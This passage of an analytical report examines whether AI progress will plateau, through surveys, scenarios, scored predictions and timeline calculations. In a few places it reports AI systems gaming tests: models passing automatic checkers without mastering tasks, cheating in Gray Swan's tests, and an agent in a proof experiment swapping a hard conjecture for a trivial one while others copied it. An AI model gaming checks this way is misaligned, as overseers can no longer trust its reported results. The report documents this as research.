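METR's time horizon is an especially poor test of whether errors in human knowledge hold models back. A program can score its tasks, and the argument from errors implies no obstacle on tasks of that kind. Neither ten more doublings of the horizon nor a sudden halt would therefore be evidence for or against the argument.

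Errors in human knowledge may not explain the weak results on judgment tasks, because reinforcement learning has trouble with such tasks anyway. Designing a useful test of AI also takes experience and taste, and a model could lack both without believing anything false.

A more informative graph would show the accuracy of successive generations of models on two sets of equally hard questions, one where experts corrected a mistaken belief only after the training data ended and one where the experts were right. If inherited errors are the obstacle, accuracy should stay low on the first set and rise on the second. If accuracy rose on both sets or stalled on both, any plateau would have to have another cause.

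## Expert opinion and the record of past predictions

AI researchers might see a limit coming before it appears in any trend line. People who argue that most researchers do see one coming usually cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. AAAI (2025) reported that 76 percent of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

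### What the survey asked

Of the 475 people who took part, 67 percent were mainly in academia and 19 percent in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Most probably had no inside knowledge of the largest training runs. Participants also chose which topics to answer questions about. A little over 55 percent chose reasoning and 31 percent chose robots and other AI with a body, so the 76 percent is probably a share of a smaller group that chose AGI. News coverage left out this detail. For example, TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* gives the figure as the view of 475 researchers.

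It also describes the question as being about adding computing power and data to current models, which is narrower than "current AI approaches". In early 2025, some respondents may have taken that phrase to mean pretraining on ever more text, while others may have included reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, which was then quite new. The first group's view could have been right about pretraining and consistent with everything that happened in 2026, because developers had stopped relying on pretraining alone.

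The answers contain no date either. A respondent who expects a new approach to succeed in 2028 and one who expects no such success before 2080 would both tick "very unlikely". The question also did not mention a plateau. Someone might expect current methods to keep improving for decades and to automate a large part of the economy without ever producing AGI.

When asked what minimum share of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be "symbolic", 62 percent of those who answered said at least half. Symbolic techniques manipulate explicit statements by fixed rules, as a proof checker does. These respondents could claim some support from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which combined a language model with the symbolic system Lean. But Claude developed most of the arguments and Lean checked them, so it's hard to say what share of the techniques was symbolic.

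AAAI's chapter on factual accuracy comes closest to the argument from errors in human knowledge. It calls the accuracy and trustworthiness of AI systems the largest topic in AI research, and says that most scientists are pessimistic about solving the problem soon. It adds that letting a model look things up doesn't necessarily help, because a system that searches the whole web can pick up false claims and even satire. But scientists can doubt that false statements will soon be eliminated without expecting progress to stop. Over the following 20 months, models became far more capable but continued to make things up.

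### Scenarios are not forecasts

Several public bodies have described possible futures in which AI progress slows, but these are scenarios, not official predictions. The OECD published four possible trajectories to 2030, including a stall and a slowdown, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates with aircraft and antibiotics. The OECD said it meant to give analysts a baseline for thinking about later developments.

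The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives no probabilities for its five scenarios, which reflects how they were chosen. For the original set in 2023, the team picked five important uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. It removed the combinations that made no sense, leaving 13, and experts then voted for the five that were most diverse and informative. Because they were voting for diversity, an unlikely scenario could easily beat a likely one that resembled another on the list. The 2026 update kept most of this framework and put estimates of likelihood outside its scope.

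AI progress slows in two of the five scenarios. In "Slow Burn", AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks by 2030, few organizations adopt it widely, and the economy gains very little. In "Open Frontier", AI is equally capable but much more widely adopted, many workers lose their jobs, and the economy grows modestly. So even if a government knew that progress would slow, it could not infer how much AI would change the country by 2030. The office also expects capabilities to keep increasing, and notes that companies could get more out of existing models by building better products around them.

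*The future of AI*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), includes a more detailed scenario called "Plateau", which begins in mid-2025. Developers run out of good text, and synthetic data proves expensive and ineffective. They then train models against automatic checkers, but each field needs its own checker, and the models learn to pass the checks without mastering the tasks. Investors lose interest. By late 2026, progress has slowed further.

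The story comes with dates, so we can compare it with what happened. It was right that coding agents would be routine in software teams by mid-2026, and right about the cheating, which Gray Swan's tests found in more than half of some models' runs. It was wrong about investment, which grew, and about the plateau, since METR's time horizons kept rising steeply. The cheating was a real problem, but it did not have the effect the story describes, at least on tasks that a program can score. CFG didn't present any of this as a forecast, so the mismatch shouldn't count against it.

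In one of the story's two endings, the plateau is also short. The leading company trains a model with five times as much computing power as any before it, and the new model can suddenly work reliably for long periods. In the other ending, the same training run produces only a small improvement, and AI stocks then crash. Both endings begin from the same world in early 2027, which fairly illustrates how little an observer in the middle of a plateau would know about its length.

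Writing a scenario doesn't commit anyone to believing it. CFG has written a plateau scenario, but its *Beyond the AI Hype* argues that transformative effects could arrive within years rather than decades. Airlines have pilots practice for engine failure because it would be serious, even though they don't expect it. Calling a plateau plausible similarly means that it is worth preparing for. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, is a little more specific about likelihood. He calls a stall possible but unlikely, though that could mean a 5 percent chance or a 35 percent chance.

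### The limits to scaling, in 2021 and 2026

In November 2026, a panel of 12 experts published the third report of Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which appears every five years. According to *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026), the panel thinks the main advances since 2021 came from building AI with ever more computing and data. This approach is now running short of new, high-quality data, and the computing for leading models costs too much. The panel expects the next phase to depend on better algorithms, smaller models and giving models more time to reason.

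The panel expects one source of progress to weaken and others to take over. Its list of conclusions doesn't read like a prediction of a plateau, though the headline does. In the list, which Smith (2026) reproduces in full in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, the panel describes the constraints as "shifting the frontier toward reasoning". In the last item, it writes that few people predicted five years ago where AI would be today, and that if the pace continues, the next five years should surprise us just as much.

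An earlier AI100 report, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), made a similar point about computing. It cited a calculation that the computing used in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012, and called such growth "unsupportable".

The 2021 panel must have been right on the narrow point. Doubling every three and a half months for five years multiplies the computing by about 145,000. If a large training run cost $5 million in 2021 and computing has since become ten times cheaper, a run in 2026 would cost over $70 billion at the old rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the computing bill for a leading run at about $500 million.

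But anyone who inferred that AI was about to level off would have been badly wrong. Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026), which announced a talk by Michael Wooldridge presenting the report of the 2026 panel he chaired, said he would ask why the field's own insiders had underestimated how far scaling would go. Growth in computing slowed, as predicted, yet the models still improved more than these experts expected, partly because developers found ways to get more out of each unit of computing.

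The same Stanford institute publishes a yearly collection of AI statistics, and the first conclusion of Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) is that "AI capability is not plateauing." This is compatible with the AI100 panel's view, which is about what developers put into models rather than what the models can do. The chapter on technical performance, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), also shows that progress was uneven. A model that could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad might be from the same generation as one that read analog clocks correctly only 50.1 percent of the time.

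### Two disappointments that looked like a plateau

Twice in the past two years, a new model from OpenAI convinced many people that the plateau had arrived.

The first time was in November 2024, when The Information and other news outlets reported that OpenAI's next large model, then called Orion, was a much smaller improvement on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. OpenAI released it as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and the reaction was lukewarm. TechSpot reported that Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who contributed to the AAAI report, told New Scientist that the benefits of conventional scaling had plateaued.

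The second disappointment was GPT-5, released in August 2025. After waiting more than two years, many users found it only slightly better than the models they already had, and critics took this as confirmation that making models larger no longer helped much.

However, GPT-5 was not a larger model in the relevant sense. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that OpenAI used less pretraining for it than for its predecessor. AI companies did not have enough computing power to scale up pretraining and also run the experiments that make new models more efficient, nor did they have enough in one place for a sufficiently large training run. OpenAI could have waited another year, but under pressure from competitors, it used reasoning to release a better model by the summer. Transformer adds that these constraints are now changing.

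By METR's measure, capability as a whole was still rising when OpenAI released GPT-5, the model that seemed to confirm the plateau. The long-run trend would have put the time horizon at about 100 minutes by then, and METR's first estimate for GPT-5 was 137 minutes. GPT-5 could not show what ten times as much pretraining would do, because nobody had tried it.

The mismatch may arise partly because people compare a new model with the last one they used. GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, and OpenAI released several better models before GPT-5, so each step looked small. The questions most people ask a chatbot had also become too easy to reveal a difference. In both episodes, though, the critics were right that pretraining alone was giving smaller visible improvements for its cost, and the companies acted as if they agreed by moving their spending elsewhere.

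### Scoring "A Bear Case"

Most predictions of a plateau are too vague to be proved wrong. A good exception is *A Bear Case*, which the AI safety researcher Thane Ruthenis posted in March 2025, between the two disappointments. He expected none of the known ways of improving AI to lead to AGI. He avoided the word "plateau" for pretraining because he expected progress to continue, but he thought less and less of that progress would make models generally smarter.

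His explanation was that language models are good only at problems whose solutions appear in the training text and at very similar problems, whereas people are good or bad at whole fields. Models seem to do more than this, he argued, only because nobody has a clear idea of what the training text contains. A person who brainstorms with a model picks out the good ideas and then credits the model with them.

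These are his main predictions and how they stood in early December 2026:

| Prediction | Could it have failed by now? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning will make models reliable tools for some fixed tasks | Yes | Held |
| GPT-5 will improve on GPT-4.5 by less than GPT-4.5 did on GPT-4, and later versions will continue the pattern | Yes | Failed for the models OpenAI released; untested for pretraining alone |
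| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, will probably be beaten by the end of 2025 | Yes | Failed |
| Reports of AI making discoveries by itself will turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked | Yes | Failed in mathematics |
| Models will remain very bad at staying on target through long, complex work | Partly, since he gave no length | Failed on tasks a program can score |
| Reinforcement learning will not carry over much beyond fields with easy checking | Partly, since "much" is vague | Open, with some support |
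| Into the 2030s, language models will be useful tools but not autonomous workers | No | Open |
| AGI will need a different approach | No | Open |

The prediction about GPT-5 is hard to score because it can be read in two ways. Ruthenis had in mind models with about 100, 1,000 and 10,000 times the scale of GPT-4, and he suspected that OpenAI would give the name GPT-5 to something else, which it did. If the prediction is about pretraining, as his wording suggests, nobody has tested it. If it means that new GPT models would bring only "subtle quality-of-life improvements", it was clearly wrong by the time GPT-6 Astra could do tasks that take people a week.

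Ruthenis expected too much of AI on FrontierMath, though he allowed that the test might last for years. By the December 2025 deadline, the best models had reached only about 40 percent on the main set of problems. He also doubted that AI would cause major changes even in mathematics, but within a year of the deadline models had helped to settle several of the field's most famous problems. Forecasters more often make the opposite mistake, underestimating models on tests and overestimating them on the work the tests are supposed to represent.

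The prediction about discoveries failed most clearly, because Ruthenis had said exactly what would be wrong with reports of them. He examined three reports from early 2025. In one, most of the improvements came from a model exploiting flaws in the test. In another, scientists had chosen a problem because they already knew it had an accessible answer, then picked the right hypothesis from several the model offered. These criticisms were fair to the reports he had seen, but they don't apply to the unit distance conjecture, where the model's answer contradicted what most mathematicians believed, or to a proof that Lean has checked. Cherry-picking also matters less for a proof than for most evidence, because a proved theorem is true no matter how many other problems the model failed to solve.

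These discoveries also count against his explanation. No text contained a disproof of the unit distance conjecture, and if the solution to the Riemann hypothesis counts as close to something in the training text, it's hard to think of a solution that wouldn't. Part of the explanation still holds, because Alpöge did steer Claude's search, but he couldn't have supplied the whole proof by reading meaning into vague output.

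Ruthenis claimed that models were about as bad at long tasks as in the days of GPT-3.5, and only had a larger stock of memorized templates. METR's time horizon has risen nearly 5,000-fold since GPT-3.5, or about twelve doublings. Ruthenis had objected in advance that METR's tasks are unrealistically tidy, and Naam's finding that horizons on real work were 33 to 41 times shorter supports him. Models do worse on messy work, but a gap of that size takes only five or six doublings to close, so it doesn't account for the growth.

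The claim about checking matters most to the argument from errors in human knowledge, and it has not been refuted. Ruthenis thought that reinforcement learning would not cause rapid self-improvement in "soft" domains, and that using other models as judges would bring a one-time benefit. The models' weak results on METR's judgment tasks in November 2026 fit this view. But models have become much better at finding errors in scientific papers, a task that no automatic checker can fully score. Nobody can measure progress in soft domains well enough to tell whether it is slow or just hard to see.

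Ruthenis also wrote that if mathematics were solved, he would not know how to estimate the consequences, and the rest of his predictions might no longer hold. He didn't define "solved", so he could still say that this hasn't happened. A fair reading is that he named the kind of evidence that should make him less confident, and that a great deal of it has since appeared.

A commenter on the post objected to another list of observations that Ruthenis said would persuade him. The list included solving programming and making human decision-makers unnecessary, and the commenter argued that an AI that met these conditions would already be AGI. Another commenter defended the list because people had often named an intermediate test, such as chess, and then watched a machine pass it without becoming generally intelligent. Both had a point, since demanding tests protect a skeptic from being fooled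 but also mean that he will recognize AGI later than most people.

*A Bear Case* is pessimistic about language models but still predicts AGI within decades. Ruthenis guessed that someone would find the remaining ideas in 5 to 15 years, so between 2030 and 2040. He called his view "fairly optimistic" because he thinks AGI would by default kill everyone within a year. His view of language models matches that of the 76 percent in the AAAI survey, but many people outside the field would consider his timeline alarmingly short.

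### Claims that models generalize badly

Other critics make fewer predictions and focus on what language models lack. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs his own company, said that the models generalize dramatically worse than people. He described one student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and another who practices for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thought the models were a more extreme version of the first.

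He expected the current approach to make some further progress and then stall, and he gave 5 to 20 years for a system that learns as well as a person. He didn't date the stall, so the progress of 2026 can't refute that forecast. Researchers can test how well a model learns compared with a person by measuring how much practice it needs for a new skill. A long list of achievements is the wrong kind of evidence, because a model that has practiced everything in advance could accomplish a great deal and still learn slowly. His claim implies a plateau only if we also assume that developers can't supply practice for the jobs that matter.

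François Chollet, another prominent critic, made a more testable claim. *Future of AI*, a chapter in his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, describes maintaining language models as "a constant game of whack-a-mole". He says that when users find a question that a model gets wrong, such as a changed version of the Monty Hall problem, developers patch that question without fixing the underlying weakness. He also says that more than 25,000 people are employed full time to write better answers, and that models will fail even on patched questions after a small change.

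Chollet was right that sensitivity to wording was a real problem, but wrong to suggest that developers could only patch it one question at a time. The best models now rarely change their verdict when someone rewords a logic puzzle, and nobody could have patched every version by hand. But they still answer the easy questions of *Humanity's First Exam* inconsistently, which is a weakness of the kind Chollet describes.

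Chollet also built a test, ARC-AGI, of what he thinks is missing. The solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Memorized knowledge helps little because every puzzle has its own rule. GPT-4o scored about 5 percent in 2024. In December of that year, OpenAI's o3, which reasons before it answers, scored about 76 percent, and Chollet accepted that it had a real ability to adapt to new tasks. He then released a harder version. His original criticism was correct for models that answer at once, but developers overcame that limit by changing the training.

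In 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a broader case in Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He argued that deep learning is unreliable in unusual situations and proposed combining neural networks with symbolic systems. One system he cited labeled an apple an iPod because someone had stuck a paper with the word "iPod" on it, and another mistook an overturned bus on a snowy road for a snowplow. The title soon looked wrong, since ChatGPT appeared later that year. Mathematical results from 2026 support his proposed remedy better than they support the title. His prediction is hard to score because the bold claim failed while the modest one partly held, a common problem with predictions that lack a date or a number.

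### A deadline that optimists missed

Optimists have made failed predictions too, and Marcus's essay opens with a well-known one. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because it was completely obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years. His prediction was easier to check than most because it named a job and a deadline. Marcus pointed out that by 2022 AI had not replaced a single radiologist.

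Hinton was right that neural networks would get better at reading images, but his prediction treated a task that a computer could be scored on as if it were a radiologist's whole job. According to Marcus, part of the problem was that most of the systems looked only at the image, with little or no understanding of the text that describes a patient's history, and they sometimes mistook dirt on an image for something in the patient. A radiologist also has to handle unusual cases that the training images lack.

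It would be easy to make the optimists' mistake again with today's time horizons. A model that can do a week-long programming task half the time, when a program can check the result, has not thereby replaced a programmer for a week. The optimists' record is therefore a reason to doubt economic forecasts based on test scores. The pessimists correctly saw that the current method would not fix what models couldn't yet do, but they wrongly assumed that no other method would come along soon. Their record is a reason to doubt forecasts that test scores will stop rising.

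### How much the failures prove

Predictions of a plateau have kept failing since 2022, so people may reasonably want to ignore the next one. The usual reply is that past growth doesn't rule out a limit, and that early predictions of a plateau would fail even if one were coming. A small calculation shows how far each side is right.

The table compares three views of the chance that an overall plateau begins in a given year, assuming that chance is the same every year. The second column gives the probability that no plateau begins within five years, which is roughly the time since Marcus's essay.

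| Chance of a plateau each year | No plateau in five years | Plateau within the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 3 percent | 99.9 percent |
| 10 percent | 59 percent | 65 percent |
| 2 percent | 90 percent | 18 percent |

Someone who began by finding the first two views equally likely should now give the first only about 5 percent. The record is therefore strong evidence against repeated claims that the plateau has arrived. But someone who began by finding a 10 percent and a 2 percent annual chance of a plateau equally likely should still give the higher figure about 40 percent. A plateau within a decade is more likely than not at the higher rate and improbable at the lower one, so five years without a plateau are only weak evidence about whether one will come within a decade.

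AAAI notes that the field has been through several "winters", periods when AI fell short of its promoters' promises and lost support. Skeptics were right in those years. Most of the plateaus came before 2022, when language models began to attract wide attention, so a record that starts then leaves them out. Going back to the 1950s includes them, but most of the systems involved had little in common with a language model, and they never earned the kind of revenue that now pays for research.

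The recent predictions failed in much the same way. In 2021, the AI100 panel saw that computing could not keep doubling every three and a half months. In 2024 and 2025, critics saw that pretraining was bringing smaller improvements. Ge and colleagues then fitted S-curves to the technologies of the time. Each identified something that was running out or could be expected to, but each time developers got further improvements from something else, such as reasoning, better algorithms or AI systems that help with the research. A new prediction that some input will run out should therefore include an argument that nothing can replace it.

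The argument from errors in human knowledge gives a reason, at least in outline, why more computing and better algorithms won't create a fast and trustworthy way to check answers in a field that has none. So the past failures count for less against this argument than against the others. None of the failed predictions was about beliefs that nearly everyone shares. The closest prediction is Ruthenis's claim that reinforcement learning won't carry over to fields without easy checking, which is still unresolved.

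The failures do weaken one defense of the argument. In March 2025, a skeptic could point to the lack of discoveries as a sign that models in any field only rearrange what people have written. Since the mathematical results of 2026, that defense works only for fields where checking is hard. Critics who want credit for a prediction about those fields will have to give a year and name either a question on which they think the experts are wrong or a kind of judgment they think models won't acquire. Ruthenis did something like this for mathematics, so we can say that he was mistaken.

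## How much a plateau would delay transformative AI

Even if every step of the argument from errors in human knowledge is right, it does not imply a date for transformative AI. A forecaster would also have to estimate how likely a barrier is and how long it would last, then combine those estimates with the dates they would expect without one.

### A worked example

Here is how that works with invented numbers. Suppose that without a barrier, transformative AI has a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2030 and a 90 percent chance by 2035. With a barrier, the chances are only 10 and 30 percent. Someone who gives the barrier a probability *w* should expect arrival by a certain year with probability

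*P* = (1 − *w*) · *P*(without a barrier) + *w* · *P*(with a barrier).

For *w* = 0.3, the chance of arrival by 2030 is 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 10, or 38 percent. The rest of the table is calculated the same way. The medians are calculated assuming the probability rises at a constant rate between 2030 and 2035.

| Weight on the barrier | By 2030 | By 2035 | After 2035 or never | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
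| 0 percent | 50 percent | 90 percent | 10 percent | 2030 |
| 30 percent | 38 percent | 72 percent | 28 percent | near 2032 |
| 60 percent | 26 percent | 54 percent | 46 percent | near 2034 |
| 100 percent | 10 percent | 30 percent | 70 percent | after 2035 |

Giving the plateau argument a 30 percent weight delays the median date for transformative AI by less than two years but nearly triples the chance that it arrives after 2035. Two people can therefore name almost the same median year and still disagree sharply about whether to plan for a long wait. If the argument's four uncertain premises each had an 80 percent chance of being true, the weight would be about 41 percent. The median would then fall between 2032 and 2033, and the chance of arrival after 2035 would be about 35 percent.

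The weight on a barrier should also rise as time passes without transformative AI. If transformative AI has not arrived by 2030, a weight of 30 percent rises to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.35), or about 44 percent, because that outcome was 90 percent likely with a barrier and 50 percent likely without one. If it has still not arrived by 2035, the weight rises to 75 percent.

The example assumes that a barrier would probably last beyond 2035. If transformative AI instead had a 60 percent chance of arriving by then despite the barrier, the chance of a later date would be 19 percent with a 30 percent weight on the barrier. Halving that weight under the original assumption would give the same figure, so the estimate depends heavily on how long a barrier would last.

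### How long a new method would take

Byrnes expects language models to fall short of transformative AI, but he doesn't think we can therefore feel safe for decades. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, he was fairly confident only that transformative AI would not arrive in 2023 or 2024. The field had changed beyond recognition in the previous 10 or 20 years, and he thought another 10 or 20, which would be 2033 to 2043, would be more than enough for researchers to invent a new technique, refine it and scale it up. Ruthenis guessed 5 to 15 years from 2025, and Sutskever 5 to 20. All three ranges are personal judgments, but they show that people can be very skeptical of language models and still expect a fairly short delay.

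Byrnes also suspects that the new technique will not need much more computing power than developers already have. He estimates that a human brain does fewer calculations per second than a single good graphics chip, and that it almost certainly has less memory than a thousand of them. With better algorithms, a system the size of GPT-4 or much smaller might therefore be enough, although a brain also benefits from whatever evolution built into it. If a system that size is enough, the computing power that companies have bought for language models also speeds up the search for the technique, because many teams can test ideas at full size, though this helps only if they have good ideas.

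A plateau might itself speed up the search for new methods. Byrnes opposes a pause on large training runs partly because he thinks work on larger models competes with work on better algorithms. Like a pause, a plateau would presumably shift money and researchers from larger models to new methods.

The blogger Scott Alexander tries to put numbers on the wait in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb which says that if something has lasted *T* years so far, it will probably last about *T* more. A simple formula reproduces his figures. The chance that the wait continues for more than another *y* years is

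*T* / (*T* + *y*).

Researchers introduced the transformer nine years ago. The median wait for an equally important discovery is therefore nine years, and there is a 25 percent chance that it takes three years or less, since the chance of a longer wait is 9/(9 + 3), or 75 percent. Modern deep learning dates from about 2010, which gives a median wait of 16 years and a 25 percent chance of about five years or less. Alexander concludes that even someone who thinks AGI needs a discovery this important should give it a 25 percent chance of coming within three to five years. That is about as soon as many people expect AGI from language models alone.

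The formula also gives a 25 percent chance that the next discovery like the transformer takes more than 27 years, and that the next one like deep learning takes more than 48. The result depends on which past discovery the missing one is compared to. Alexander's list of milestones includes the multilayer perceptron, an early neural network from 1967. If AGI needs a discovery of that size, the chance of having found it doesn't reach 25 percent for almost 20 years. The history of AI doesn't show which milestone is the right comparison, so the estimate mostly reflects how far from AGI one already thought current methods were.

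Alexander expects the wait to be shorter than the rule suggests because the number of AI researchers has grown enormously and AI can increasingly help them, though later discoveries may be harder. He also expects little delay between the discovery and its use. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but developers spent most of that time building up computing power that they now have.

This calculation assumes that it takes two years to turn a discovery into transformative AI. If the discovery needed is as important as deep learning, the formula gives an 11 percent chance that transformative AI arrives by 2030 and a 30 percent chance that it arrives by 2035. These are almost exactly the chances in the worked example. If the discovery needed is as important as the transformer, the chances are 18 and 44 percent. The barrier in the example is therefore large, but well within the range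 that skeptics have in mind.

Alexander predicts that companies will leave new paradigms alone while language models keep improving, then spend a few confused months trying out the available proposals once progress stops. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, published in Transformer, describes a handful of researchers who have already left leading AI companies to work on alternatives, such as models of the physical world and systems that learn by reinforcement alone. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus quotes Altman, the head of OpenAI, as betting that there is another architecture as big an improvement as the transformer was. Marcus treats this as an admission that language models won't lead to AGI. It is also a reason to expect a shorter plateau, because the largest companies would not be starting their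 search from nothing.

All of this fits Byrnes's kind of plateau better than one caused by errors in human knowledge. A new architecture can remove a barrier created by the old one. But if a field has no quick way to test answers, a better learner would still have to wait for the results of a ten-year trial, although it might learn more from each trial and need fewer.

### One missing idea or several

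Alexander's estimate covers a single discovery. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate from 2025, one of the main disagreements between the AI safety researchers Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski is how many discoveries are missing. Demski gave AGI a 60 percent chance of arriving by 2030. Benson-Tilsen gave the leading companies' current line of work less than a 4 percent chance of producing it by then.

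Benson-Tilsen argues that a powerful mind probably requires several ideas about algorithms. Evolution found them through an immense search that tested every change to the brain over whole lifetimes. People have found few such ideas, and he doesn't think the abilities of language models are strong evidence that we have most of them. He says we should have taken our surprise at those abilities partly as evidence that the models were more intelligent than we expected, and partly as evidence that the tasks required less intelligence. Without good evidence about how many ideas are missing, he would spread his probability over many decades.

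He also thinks human writing leaves out most of what a model would need to learn about discovery. Mathematicians publish the finished proof and omit the false starts, the half-formed combinations and the small instincts that led them to give up on an approach. On this view, correcting every false statement in the training text would still leave it inadequate and would not end the plateau.

Demski, like Cotton-Barratt, accepts that progress from pretraining alone could stop near human level. But he points out that developers have already raised this ceiling twice. Training on human feedback raised it to the quality that people can recognize, even if they could not have produced it, and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards raised it to whatever a test can measure. He expects more changes of this kind. An attendee at an earlier live debate objected that every fix might reveal another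 unforeseen weakness. Demski replied that AI researchers can keep trying until no weaknesses remain, since they usually lose little when an attempt to make a model more capable fails.

Demski and Benson-Tilsen also disagree about what the BabyLM Challenge shows. Researchers in the challenge train language models on about as much language as a person learns from, and some of these models have matched GPT-2. Demski concludes that models may need so much text mainly because developers have had little reason to make them learn from less. Benson-Tilsen is unimpressed, because GPT-2 is far less capable than a person who has read as much as the BabyLM models.

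Demski complained that when he asked a model to prove a new theorem, the proof usually hid a basic logical error. He guessed that better training could solve the problem, and the events of 2026 support his guess, since models have now produced proofs of famous conjectures that Lean accepts. These proofs don't settle whether models can invent the kind of idea that Benson-Tilsen considers missing, because a model can prove a very hard theorem with existing concepts.

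The more ideas are missing, the longer it is likely to take to find them all. Suppose researchers look for all the missing ideas at once, and each has a 10 percent chance of being found in any given year. If one idea is missing, the chance of finding it within nine years is 61 percent. If three are missing, the chance of finding them all in that time is 23 percent. If AI doubled the yearly chance to 20 percent, these figures would rise to 87 and 65 percent, so AI's help would make more difference when several ideas are missing.

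Benson-Tilsen thinks AI is unlikely to speed up the relevant research by much more than a factor of two. In his view, ideas of this kind take deep knowledge and long struggle, and most researchers never have one, so extra free time would not produce ten times as many. He also thinks that AI companies are working on something else, so speeding up their work won't help. But in the calculation above, a factor of two is enough to make an unlikely success likely.

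Demski writes that his estimate of when superintelligence will arrive has depended heavily on whom he talked to last. His median is decades away after talking with Benson-Tilsen, and less than ten years away after talking with people who expect it soon.

### Whether flawed models can remove their own limits

AI already does a large share of the work of developing AI. In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which estimates how much of the company's research and development Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic examined internal records, such as Slack messages, and rated the work on a scale devised by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general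 instruction while a person supervises.

In August, Claude led 26 percent of the work that Anthropic measured, up from less than 1 percent in February. It led or collaborated closely with people on more than 90 percent. None of the work reached AL5, where a model would by itself find a problem, decide what to do about it, test a solution and put it into use.

These figures show who does the work, but not how much faster the research goes. If AI does a share *f* of the work *s* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

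1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

Even if Claude finished its 26 percent instantly, the work as a whole would be only 1.35 times as fast. Amdahl's law describes this limit, which Anthropic has encountered. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the company found human review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more code.

The real speedup could be higher than 1.35, because Claude also helps with work that it doesn't lead. But AI can also do a large share of the work without speeding it up much. A 2025 post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, guessed that even if AI wrote 90 percent of a company's code, its engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to write a lot of code that has little value. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled is more relevant than any measure of the share of work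 AI does, although it covers only well-defined tasks.

The strongest claims about AI improving itself concern an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI builds a better one even faster. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), Naam argues that this feedback would have to be about 5 to 10 times as strong as it is now to sustain itself. He expects AI to improve extremely quickly compared with other technologies, but he thinks each improvement takes more resources than the last and that better AI may be needed just to maintain the current pace.

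To see roughly what his estimate would imply, suppose that each unit of progress helps researchers make another *r* units. The total is 1 + *r* + *r*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *r*) if *r* is less than 1 and grows without limit if *r* is 1 or more. A loop 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself has an *r* between 0.1 and 0.2, so it adds 11 to 25 percent to the progress that people would have made anyway.

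METR's later estimate suggests a stronger effect, but the two are hard to compare because Naam asks whether progress would keep accelerating without growing resources, whereas METR estimated how much faster one company's models were improving while its resources grew. Naam says that he could be wrong and that the field needs better data. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, likewise finds the evidence too limited either to detect an intelligence explosion in advance or to rule one out.

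But AI would not have to start an explosion to end a plateau. If it only doubled the speed of the search and never sped it up further, a ten-year wait would shrink to five. Demski relies on a similar idea when he argues that models can remain bad at many things as long as they are good at the work that leads to better models.

This help may also grow faster than research gets harder. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, cites an estimate that keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training that many people takes decades. If effective computing power for AI grows tenfold every year, a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers after little more than a year. But they would still have to wait for experiments, and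 Genewein and colleagues note that adding researchers does not speed up a chip factory or a chemical reaction.

The larger problem for the errors argument is knowing whether a flaw is gone in a field where answers are hard to check. Genewein and colleagues call this the "evaluation problem" and consider it one of the most plausible practical barriers to AI that improves itself. They describe an experiment which shows that models can both exploit a bad test and help to reveal that it is bad. AI agents were trying to prove increasingly hard conjectures when one discovered a bug that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Several agents noticed the cheating, tried to alert the organizers and finally staged a boycott.

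The same report describes an "abstraction barrier", which resembles Silver and Sutton's point about agents that learn only from human thought. Genewein and colleagues think it very unlikely that a model trained on texts from before Newton could have reasoned its way to general relativity, because it would have lacked ideas such as calculus. Asimov Press's *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* makes a similar argument about electricity. A system trained on nineteenth-century measurements might have predicted them perfectly, but it would never have led to radio without Maxwell's simpler theory.

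Both examples are thought experiments, and neither model would have been able to run experiments or use tools, as agents now can. If the barrier is real, it would delay the search for new AI methods only if those methods also require new concepts, but it would delay other sciences either way.

### Why forecasters changed their dates

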